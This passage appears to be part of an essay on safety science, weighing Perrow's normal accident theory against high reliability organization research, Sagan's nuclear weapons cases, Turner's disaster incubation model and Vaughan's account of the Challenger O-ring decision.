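A more serious objection is that somebody did foresee the accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also built by Babcock & Wilcox, lost its feedwater too. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the supervisor on duty that day, describes a relief valve opening and failing to close, as one later did at Three Mile Island. According to Perrow, the Davis-Besse operators also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of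 capacity and they found the open valve before the core was damaged.

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then proposed warning every plant with similar equipment not to cut back the water too soon. Their memo stalled in the customer service department. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer, had meanwhile described much the same sequence in a report, which Babcock & Wilcox received eleven months before the accident. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident even in Perrow's sense, and that management failures readily explain it. He considers failures to pass on information especially important in disasters generally.

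Perrow had already given several replies in his 1981 article. He argued that warnings stand out only after an accident, and that utilities were sending the regulator thousands of event reports that nobody had a reasonable system for analysing. The builder's own experts also disagreed about the right advice, and some shared the operators' fear that leaving the pumps on would make the pressurizer go solid. After the accident the builder told plants to leave the pumps running, but within months this advice proved dangerous at another plant, and the builder moved back towards the old instructions.

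He also questioned whether bad management could explain why this plant had the accident. Ammonia plants, which belong to an older industry, averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year and a fire every 11 months. If most complex plants are in poor repair, then poor repair does not distinguish Three Mile Island from plants that never melted a core. In his 2001 article he argues more generally that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

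The dispute over the pumps is a good reason not to call the company's silence simple negligence. The lack of a sensor showing the relief valve's actual position is harder to defend. Such valves had stuck open at least eleven times at other plants, and the sensor would have given the operators at Three Mile Island the information they most needed. People could see the use of such a sensor without foreseeing the whole chain of events. Hopkins therefore has the stronger argument about this accident. Part of the problem is Perrow's definition, which does not specify who must have failed to anticipate the interaction. A few engineers elsewhere had anticipated it, though the operators had not.

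Few other accidents are system accidents either. According to the course summary, Perrow counted about 300 accidents a year at American nuclear plants and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of them were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them minor. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents belong.

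### Does coupling predict anything?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that complex, tightly coupled industries do not have worse safety records than others. Perrow's theory implies that they should, because tight coupling is supposed to turn small failures into large ones. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and airliners crash very rarely, yet Perrow classes both as complex and tightly coupled, along with nuclear plants. Mining, which he considers fairly loosely coupled, has always been dangerous.

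Much of this criticism does not bear on Perrow's grid, which concerns system accidents. He attributes most deaths in mines to ordinary component failures, such as a bulldozer reversing over a worker. Leveson and colleagues also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing plants with high accident rates, but Perrow put chemical plants in the same cell as nuclear reactors, so their record supports his argument.

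Their complaint about measurement is stronger. Perrow places a whole industry at one point on the grid, although engineers can build reactors or aircraft with very different amounts of slack. He also lists examples instead of giving a way to measure either property. He concedes in a footnote that he may have judged an industry's coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the grid would agree with the accident record partly because he used that record to draw it. He says a proper test would need stricter concepts and industries he had not examined.

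Frederick Wolf's refinery studies are among the few attempts at such a test. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (Wolf, 2001) applied a statistical test to plants within one industry. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) reports figures for 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf used a refinery's resources as an indicator of coupling, since a plant with more money, equipment and staff has more slack. He found a statistically significant relationship between these resources and reliability (p = .01). If there were no real relationship, a result at least this strong would turn up in about one in a hundred such studies.

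Comparing refineries with one another is an improvement because it avoids comparing the dangers of a mine with those of an airliner. But the p-value does not measure the size of the effect, and a refinery with ample resources may also have better managers and newer equipment. Reliability is also not the same as safety. Even without these problems, the result would show only that slack helps, which Perrow's critics accept, and not that any accident is inevitable.

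### Safeguards that add complexity

Adding one safety device to the plant with 100 parts creates 100 new pairs of parts and 4,950 new groups of three. Perrow argues that safeguards fail in this way, by creating new interactions. The publisher's description of Perrow's 1999 edition gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the 1986 meltdown.

His most vivid case comes from NORAD, the command that warns of missile attacks on North America. In June 1980 some American command posts received warnings of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents had caused the warnings. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent out a test message in the same format as a real warning, but with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip changed the zero to a two. NORAD had no screen showing what it was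 sending, much as the panel at Three Mile Island did not show whether the valve was open.

The false message came from testing the lines, which was itself a precaution. But officers recognized the alarm as false within about three minutes, because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a launch. Engineers call such separate sources of the same information redundancy, and here this safeguard stopped the false alarm from going further. The case shows that added safeguards can do harm, but not that they do more harm than good, and Perrow offers no general way to tell which will be greater.

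Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy has limits, but they point out that it is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous substance with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or choose plugs that fit only the right socket. Such changes often make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to predict every cause of an accident to limit the damage. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing what might sink it.

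Perrow's own account of Three Mile Island contains evidence for this. The original design allowed the reactor to keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved money on shutdowns but meant relying on the relief valve. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, to reduce reliance on the valve.

Perrow agrees that redesign can work. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser. A jet engine has fewer complex interactions than a piston engine, for example, and fixed routes and separation rules gave air traffic control more slack. He allows that nuclear plants may become highly reliable in time. His reservation is that safer designs can be less efficient or more expensive. Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones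 but far less efficient, and the American industry scaled up a submarine reactor to get cheaper power. Leveson and colleagues likewise say that engineers accept complexity and tight coupling for the sake of performance. If both sides are right, accidents are inevitable at most for particular designs that people chose over safer ones.

### Who should be in control?

In a tightly coupled plant, there is no time to debate a response. Perrow concludes that control has to be centralized, with operators following procedures at once, because only people at the top can see the state of the whole plant. But in a complex plant the procedures will sometimes be wrong, and only the people close to the equipment may be able to tell, so control has to be decentralized. He writes that he and his colleagues could see the need for both kinds of control but not a way to have both.

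At Three Mile Island, operators followed a central instruction not to let the pressurizer fill completely with water. The instruction was sensible, but following it did harm. If the operators had felt free to ignore it, they might have saved the core, but on another day they might have burst a pipe. Perrow reports that risky organizations usually err towards centralization, which suits the people who design and manage them. He is less sure how widespread the conflict between central and local control is. In chemical plants he found operators overriding automatic systems to isolate part of the works, but he did not know the industry well enough to say whether the conflict was harmful. Researchers who study high reliability organizations dispute this part of his argument most directly, because they think some organizations do combine central and local control.

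### What "inevitable" means

Perrow chose the word "normal" to describe what kind of system has such accidents, not how often they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. An event can be very rare at any one site and still be likely to happen somewhere. Suppose that a reactor has a serious accident on average once in every 10,000 years of operation. One reactor running for 30 years then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of an accident. But 400 reactors running for 30 years amount to 12,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of accidents is 1.2 and the chance of at least one is about 70 per cent (1 − e^−1.2).

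If engineers made accidents ten times rarer, the chance of an accident at the same 400 reactors would fall to about 11 per cent. Any risk above zero makes an accident nearly certain if enough plants run for long enough, so calling accidents inevitable in this sense does not distinguish a dangerous technology from a fairly safe one. It is more useful to ask how small the risk is, but Perrow's theory gives no way to calculate it.

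His forecasts are hard to judge for the same reason. In 1981 he gave high-risk technology another five or ten years before a disaster. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded five years later, but he did not count it as a system accident. In 1999 he described the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Few serious failures followed, but companies and governments had spent heavily on repairs, and nobody knows what would have happened without them.

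In his policy recommendations, Perrow went beyond the grid and ranked technologies by their potential for catastrophe, from accidents of either kind, and by the cost of doing without them. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought they were very dangerous and the alternatives were cheap. He would restrict DNA research and some marine transport, which are hard to give up but could be made safer with considerable effort. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic. In 2001 he added that the most dangerous systems could also be scaled back or redesigned.

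Hopkins considers the theory to be of very limited policy relevance, and this ranking partly supports his view. A reader could agree with the whole ranking without believing in system accidents, simply by thinking that meltdowns are terrible and that electricity is easy to get from other sources. The theory does add a reason not to accept better training and management as a complete answer. Perrow also left routine pollution out of his study, which affects the ranking. In 1981 he argued that idle non-nuclear power stations could replace nuclear ones more than twice over. Many of those stations burned coal or oil, so including their pollution would make abandoning nuclear power look considerably deadlier.

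### Bhopal

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, the same year Perrow's book came out, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. Perrow puts the deaths at between 4,000 and 10,000. Several hundred thousand people were injured. Water had got into a storage tank and started a violent reaction, and the refrigeration, scrubber and flare that might have contained the gas were all out of use.

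Perrow did not claim the disaster for his theory, though he easily could have, since he had classed the plant's industry as complex and tightly coupled. He thought that designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes and that the accident was clearly avoidable. He says the same of Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. These judgments are to his credit, but they put some of the best-known disasters of the period outside his theory and imply that avoidable accidents did far more harm than unavoidable ones. He had also recommended tolerating chemical plants, not abandoning them.

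Perrow asked instead why there had been only one Bhopal, when hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had existed for decades. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None became a catastrophe, because a catastrophe also requires a large quantity of the substance, the right wind, people living nearby in houses that let the gas in, and no warning. The 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, but few people were at work because it was a Saturday. After Bhopal, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, leaked a somewhat less toxic gas, and hospitals treated about 100 people. Inspectors had recently called that plant very safe, but after the leak they called it an accident waiting to happen.

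Perrow gives three reasons why avoidable accidents keep happening even where they could kill thousands. Companies press for production; investigators with an interest in the outcome blame the operators and leave the plant as it was; and the public, rather than the owners, suffers much of the harm. He reports that one large reinsurance company was making so much from currency trading that it cut back its property inspectors and took on riskier plants for the premiums. These reasons are plausible, but none of them depends on complexity or coupling. Hopkins made a similar objection when other scholars tried to add organizational interests and power to the theory. He thought they were replacing the theory instead of extending it. That seems right for Bhopal, at least, since Perrow's explanation would apply equally well to a simple plant with plenty of slack.

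## High reliability organizations

Perrow saw no way for an organization to combine central control with local judgement. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to do both. The researchers came to call them high reliability organizations, because these organizations ran hazardous technologies with far fewer serious failures than expected.

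The group chose to study the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and a Californian utility, Pacific Gas and Electric. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) write in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that the group studied the utility's management of the power grid, but Roberts's later history of the project, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant instead. She recalls that the researchers mostly watched the work, because they did not yet know enough about it to design useful questionnaires or formal interviews.

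### Aboard the carriers

The researchers followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also watched a third carrier's first sea trials. The team spent "considerable time" aboard, in port and at sea, but described this as limited exposure to a few aspects of operations.

The researchers were surprised that the aircraft carriers worked at all. Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months or so, and many of the sailors were about twenty. The manuals explained single tasks but rarely how the tasks fitted together. One researcher tried arranging aircraft on the model deck that the crew used for planning, and jammed it so badly that on the real deck the crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

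Rochlin and colleagues credited several practices. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but events during flight operations move too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop the flying if he saw danger, and was not punished if he was wrong. Officers planned the next day's flights largely by arguing with one another, and rarely needed a direct order to settle the matter. Roberts describes a general pattern in which routine decisions follow the hierarchy, but emergency decisions pass to whoever has the expertise, whatever their rank. If that is right, an organization can have both kinds of control by switching between them. The researchers thought the constant turnover also helped, because nearly everyone was teaching somebody and people had to keep justifying old habits to newcomers.

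The crews also checked one another's work continually. A landing aircraft catches a cable with its hook, and four engines below deck have to be set for the aircraft's weight and speed. Separate teams set them by hand, as many as a dozen people around the ship listened in, and two other stations repeated the settings. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft.

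This is impressive, but less so than it first appears. Experienced deck officers and chiefs thought that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one error per million settings. At that rate, a ship would make a million settings without a serious error about 37 per cent of the time (e^−1), so the *Enterprise* may have been no better than the average carrier. The researchers compared the rate to the risk of a mid-air collision on a domestic flight, but each landing needs four settings, so the risk per landing is about four in a million. The crews also did not record errors that they corrected in time, so nobody could say how often the cross-checks had been needed.

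### Five principles

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley group early on, later condensed such findings into five principles with Kathleen Sutcliffe. The online essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) explains these principles, drawing on Weick and Sutcliffe's book *Managing the Unexpected*.

The first principle is preoccupation with failure, which means treating small anomalies as possible signs of a larger problem. If a refinery pump keeps breaking down, for instance, staff should find out why as well as repair it. The second is reluctance to simplify. During the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia*, in 2003, NASA managers dismissed a foam strike because they classed it with earlier strikes that had done little harm. The third, sensitivity to operations, means that senior people stay close to the actual work. The essay gives Boeing as a counterexample,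 because it moved its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers and factories in Seattle. The fourth, commitment to resilience, means being able to carry on or recover after something has gone wrong, as in a plant where a power cut does not also stop the cooling water. The Berkeley group saw the fifth principle, deference to expertise, on the flight deck.

The principles are sensible, but hard to apply before an accident. NASA's managers relied on experience when they compared one foam strike with others, and if the shuttle had landed safely, the comparison would have looked like good judgement. Every organization has to put most odd events into familiar categories to get anything done, and the second principle gives no way to tell which events to treat as exceptions. *High reliability organizations* also points out that Weick and Sutcliffe give little prominence to things other scholars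 consider essential, such as a safety executive who does not report to the people responsible for production.

### Which organizations qualify?

In 1990 Roberts proposed identifying a high reliability organization by asking how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organization qualified if the answer was in the tens of thousands.

Dulac and colleagues object that nearly any organization would pass a test that counts the times it could have failed but did not. The exceptions are mostly very small, very new, or already closed. Most hazardous operations could in principle fail at any second, which gives them 86,400 chances to fail each day. A chemical plant that killed someone every day would still avoid disaster 86,399 times a day. If the test counts larger units, such as flights, organizations still pass but take longer. An airline with 100 flights a day and one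 crash a year would complete 36,499 safe flights a year, with a safety record far worse than that of any major airline today.

The definition leaves out the accident rate. Dulac and colleagues say that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities.

In reply, Roberts cites six criteria for a high reliability organization that Rochlin drew up in 1993. The organization must stay reliable to be allowed to operate, and must also deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade some safety for more output. It avoids learning by trial and error, because it might not get another try after the first error. It has to manage its technology in real time, since nobody can predict everything that will happen. Outsiders will also notice and criticize any decline almost immediately.

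These criteria are better because they describe the demands on an organization instead of its luck so far. They also weaken the claim implied by the name "high reliability organization", because an organization can meet all six and still have a terrible accident. The utility that ran Three Mile Island arguably met most of them. Whether such organizations are safer is therefore an empirical question.

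The Berkeley studies were not designed to find out which practices make an organization reliable. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still start with organizations they believe to be reliable, which means they select cases by the outcome they want to explain. If every safe organization trains constantly, training may be the reason, but unsafe organizations may train constantly too. Perrow had made the same complaint about accident investigators, who examine only the plants that had accidents.

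An organization can also lose the "high reliability" label after an accident. In 2001 the American submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, concluded that the submarine had gone from a high to a low reliability organization "in a matter of hours", because crew members had not questioned their captain. If organizations are reclassified once they have an accident, no accident can count as evidence against the claim that high reliability organizations avoid them.

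### Slack in the system

Dulac and colleagues also argue that the Berkeley group's examples do not contradict Perrow, because the systems are neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. The designers of air traffic control deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, restricted how controllers hand an aircraft from one to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. On a carrier in peacetime, officers can delay, divert or cancel flights. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organizations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas Perrow's theory is about interactively complex systems, in which people lack that knowledge.

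The space shuttle was much closer to the kind of system Perrow had in mind. NASA classed more than 4,000 of its components as critical and had issued over 3,000 waivers that let the shuttle fly with potential problems unresolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam came off the fuel tank but still did not fully understand why.

Safety was also an easier goal for the organizations that the Berkeley group studied. A carrier on a peacetime exercise has little reason to launch aircraft in dangerous weather, while NASA had a space station to finish. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver counting down to the launch that would effectively complete the station. Dulac and colleagues add that combat makes carriers less reliable, and cite a grounding of the *Enterprise*. But the grounding that Rochlin and colleagues describe happened off San Diego, and may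 have resulted from the Navy combining two exercises into one. This suggests that an overfull schedule can make a carrier less reliable even outside combat.

Rochlin and colleagues had already conceded part of this argument. They noted that civil air traffic controllers deliberately keep a wide safety margin, with fixed five-mile intervals between aircraft, and they considered carriers the harder case. They wrote that nobody on a carrier could know the content and order of every task. A computer system planned for the *Carl Vinson* would have required almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated, and collecting it proved close to impossible. The sailors understood their cables and aircraft very well, but the organization that operated them was too complicated for any one person to understand.

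So the objection succeeds for air traffic control but only partly for carriers. Even in air traffic control, the slack exists because controllers keep to the five-mile rule on busy days as well as quiet ones. Explaining how an organization keeps them doing that is useful, but it does not refute Perrow, who also wanted more slack.

### Sagan's test

A better test would use an organization that is clearly complex and tightly coupled. The political scientist Scott Sagan chose the one that controlled America's nuclear weapons. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) draws on formerly classified archives to compare the predictions of high reliability theory and Perrow's theory.

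Sagan did not accuse the reliability scholars of thinking that people are perfectly rational. He took their claim to be that organizations, "properly designed and managed", can make up for human weaknesses, as *High reliability organizations* quotes him. *Limits of safety*, the abstract of a conference talk on the same research, gives his reasons for doubting it: extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several to fail together, failures spread quickly, and people protect their own part of the organization instead of learning from accidents. The two sets of expectations are roughly these:

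| | High reliability theory | Perrow's theory, as Sagan developed it |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first | Other goals compete with safety |
| Redundancy | Backups make the whole more reliable than its parts | Backups add complexity and can fail together |
| Authority | People on the spot act quickly and well | Tight coupling also demands central control |
| Learning | Near misses lead to improvements | Officials hide or explain away near misses |

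Nuclear weapons are an unusually hard case for the first row of the table. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan says that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible". The weapons had to be ready for use at any moment, and must never go off by mistake. But the armed forces had strict discipline and a great deal of redundancy, and as far as the public knew, their safety record was excellent, so Perrow's theory could easily have failed here.

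Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes one of Sagan's cases from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. When the alert began, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. The base put nuclear warheads on other missiles, then launched the test missile anyway. A Soviet observer could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

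In another case from the same week, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The interceptors' job was to shoot down Soviet bombers, although Purcell (1999), in *The Limits of Safety*, a review of the book for a health journal, jokes that the bear nearly caused a nuclear strike on Cuba.

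The Thule accident best fits Sagan's argument about redundancy. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland, and scattered plutonium over the area. The base had a radar to warn of Soviet missiles, and the bomber was there partly to check whether an attack had destroyed the radar if it went silent. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at the same time, and the evidence would have looked very much like a Soviet attack. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

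Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Katzenstein's *The Missiles of 1962* (2025) likewise treats organizational malfunction as a possible cause of inadvertent war during the Cuban missile crisis.

The obvious objection is that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues remark that the same near misses could be evidence of either good luck or a well-defended system. The officer on the runway in Wisconsin, for example, did what high reliability theory recommends. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, cites a document listing at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents from 1950 to 1968, including 32 serious accidents. Blair partly credits the engineers and scientists who worked on weapon safety for the absence of a full-scale detonation.

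That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each of the 32 serious accidents had carried a 9 per cent chance of a detonation, the chance of no detonation in any of them would have been about 5 per cent (0.91^32). The record therefore rules out very high risks, but not risks that most people would consider appalling. It also provides little evidence about the risk of accidental war, which could begin with a false warning, without a detonation.

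The evidence that organizations learn from accidents is mixed. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after the Thule crash, but such bombers had already been involved in many accidents. In 1980 a dropped tool punctured the fuel tank of a Titan missile at Damascus, Arkansas, and the explosion threw its 9-megaton warhead out of the silo. Sagan recalls in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that the secretary of the Air Force then told the press that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate". Sagan's cases show convincingly that safeguards can create dangers and that officials can resist learning from them, but not how often safeguards prevented something worse, because those occasions leave fewer records.

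### Studying what goes right

Resilience engineering, which took shape in the 2000s, also looks beyond failures, to how people adjust their work to keep a system running when conditions differ from the plan. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, calls the usual approach Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. He proposes Safety-II, in which it means that as many things as possible go right. Under Safety-I, if a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, an investigator studies the one failure and ignores the 9,999 successes, although the workers may have made the same sort of adjustments every time.

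In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) rejects Hollnagel's contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II and calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not seen Safety-I practised, except perhaps in a very few unsophisticated organizations, and that Hollnagel confuses the safety of products and systems with workplace safety.

Her complaint about the label may be fair, but ordinary work is still worth studying. For instance, it is hard to judge the missed crack on Flight 232 without knowing how inspections usually went. But success can mislead too. A worker may skip a check 9,999 times without harm and cause an accident the next time. Until then, the shortcut looks just like a skilful adjustment. Telling the two apart requires studying failures and successes together.

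### Do the practices reduce accidents?

There is little evidence that adopting these practices lowers accident rates. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons with other organizations were far from complete. They came closest to an experiment when they observed a carrier whose training the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks were "visibly higher", but that was the observers' impression, not a count of accidents.

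Air traffic control has an excellent safety record. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* (IFATCA, 2025), a paper from the international controllers' federation, treats it as an exemplary case for comparing the five principles with practice, but reports a gap between the two. If controllers stay safe without fully following the theory, the spacing between aircraft probably explains part of their record.

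Hospitals have enthusiastically adopted these ideas and could provide better evidence if researchers compared adopters with similar hospitals that did not adopt them. Simply comparing incidents before and after adoption would make almost any programme look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 equally safe hospitals each average four serious incidents a year. By chance alone, about five of them will have eight or more in a given year, and those hospitals are the most likely to seek help. Their incidents would fall by about half the following year even if the help made no difference.

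## Missed warnings and the normalization of deviance

A decade before the Berkeley researchers looked for organizations that seldom failed, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters, reading the reports of public inquiries to find out what people had known beforehand. His book *Man-Made Disasters*, published in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, argued that a disaster usually develops over years, while warnings accumulate and people miss or misread them. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan later described a less obvious possibility, in which people notice a warning, discuss it carefully and get used to it.

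### The incubation period

Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the inquiries into three British disasters. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales and killed 116 children and 28 adults. In 1968 an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer over a newly automated level crossing at Hixon in England, and 11 people died. In 1973 a fire killed 50 people at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man. For his 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*, Turner added other British accidents from an 11-year period.

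These events had almost nothing technical in common, so Turner looked at what people had believed. According to a set of Brazilian teaching slides, *A incubação dos desastres*, *Man-Made Disasters* defines a disaster as an event whose serious and unintended consequences follow from the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate.

Turner divided the history of a disaster into six stages. In the first, people share beliefs about the hazards around them and take precautions to match. In the second, the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs build up, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. The third is a precipitating event, such as a slow lorry starting across a railway crossing, which shows that the precautions were inadequate. The damage follows immediately in the fourth stage, and rescuers improvise in the fifth. In the last, cultural readjustment,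 an inquiry publishes its findings and people revise their beliefs and rules.

*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, lists his four reasons why warnings fail during incubation. First, people may have rigid beliefs about where the danger lies, so they concentrate on a lesser problem or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Residents of Aberfan had complained about the tips for years. Second, information may be scattered among too many people, or strangers who don't know the site may arrive. The Summerland fire began when boys who were smoking set fire to a disused kiosk. Third, precautions lapse because the regulations are out of date or few people know them. At Hixon, nobody with the transformer telephoned the signalman before crossing, although a notice required drivers of slow loads to do so. Fourth, people are reluctant to fear the worst and play down a danger even as it grows.

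Turner thought the last mistake before a disaster mattered relatively little, because so much had already gone wrong by then. He also argued that bad luck alone was very unlikely to cause a large disaster. If somebody near the top of an organization makes a false assumption, hundreds of people may act on it efficiently, with the organization's full resources. He suggested that organizations coordinate partly by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same things. If so, some blindness comes with working together, and replacing careless staff with careful ones will not remove it.

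When asked about Turner's book, Perrow replied that there was "not much in common" between them, because Turner studied culture and he himself studied structure. An investigator following Perrow would examine how the parts of a plant connect, while one following Turner would ask who knew what, and when. The engineers' memo that stalled in a customer service department before Three Mile Island fits Turner's account better than Perrow's. Perrow later wrote that the vast majority of disasters would have organizational and, ultimately, sociocultural causes.

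### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the space shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. The designers expected no hot gas to reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one.

Vaughan reconstructed what happened next in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The engineers looked for the cause of the damage, tested how much erosion a ring could survive, and concluded that the joint had enough margin and a second ring as a backup. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted a wider range of damage. A launch at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985 let gas past a primary ring, but the backup held, and flights continued. Vaughan called this process the normalization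 of deviance. Each time, people accepted a departure from expected performance because nothing had yet gone badly wrong, and the accepted departure became the standard for judging the next one.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol and NASA held a three-hour teleconference about the next morning's launch of *Challenger*. The forecast was 31°F, just below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

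*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which extends Vaughan's idea to AI companies, stresses that the burden of proof had been reversed. Engineers had once had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but that night those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe, and the flight records they used were not convincing.

### The missing flights

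The people on the call judged the effect of temperature mainly from the seven flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. Damage had occurred on both cool and warm days, so a chart of these seven flights shows no clear trend.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, added back the 16 flights that had returned without damage to these joints, all of which had launched at 66°F or above. So all four launches below 65°F had ring damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250 (35 ÷ 8,855). The pattern is clear once all the flights are plotted, although this figure slightly overstates the evidence because nobody had chosen 65°F as the dividing line in advance.

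Dalal and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If p is the probability of damage to a joint's primary ring and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

The probability of damage to a given joint's primary O-ring was about 14 per cent at 60°F and about 82 per cent at 31°F, so at 31°F damage to at least one of the shuttle's six such joints was practically certain. To destroy the shuttle, gas also had to get past the damaged ring and then the backup. Allowing for these steps, Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 2 per cent at 60°F and at least 13 per cent at 31°F.

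These estimates depend on extending the trend well beyond the evidence. Duffner Engineering's *Space Shuttle Challenger* notes that no shuttle had flown below 53°F, so 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous flight. But the engineers on the call had a physical reason to expect trouble, since they knew that cold rubber stiffens and seals more slowly. They had no numerical estimate of the risk, and NASA had not usually asked for one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the agency's risk assessments for the shuttle as a whole were all qualitative.

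As with the accidents involving nuclear weapons, a run of successes is weak evidence of safety. If each of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last had carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the chance that all of them would succeed would still have been about 62 per cent (0.98^24). Even with a 13 per cent risk on its last flight, *Challenger* was likely to reach orbit, and if it had, managers could have cited a launch in freezing weather the next time somebody objected to the cold.

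### Did the managers gamble?

Vaughan found that NASA had largely followed its own rules before the accident. The engineers documented the erosion openly and discussed it in formal reviews, and both they and the managers sincerely believed that the earlier launches were safe. This contradicts the common explanation that managers knew the danger and took a chance to protect the schedule. Scholars call that explanation the "amoral calculator" view, in which people break a safety rule when they expect to gain more than they lose by it.

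A crude version of the gambling theory is also implausible. Launching on time would have saved the managers about a day, while losing *Challenger* grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years. A manager who thought there was a 13 per cent chance of that outcome would have waited for warmer weather, even without caring about the crew. Schedule pressure matters in Vaughan's account too, but it affects what people believe rather than how much danger they knowingly accept.

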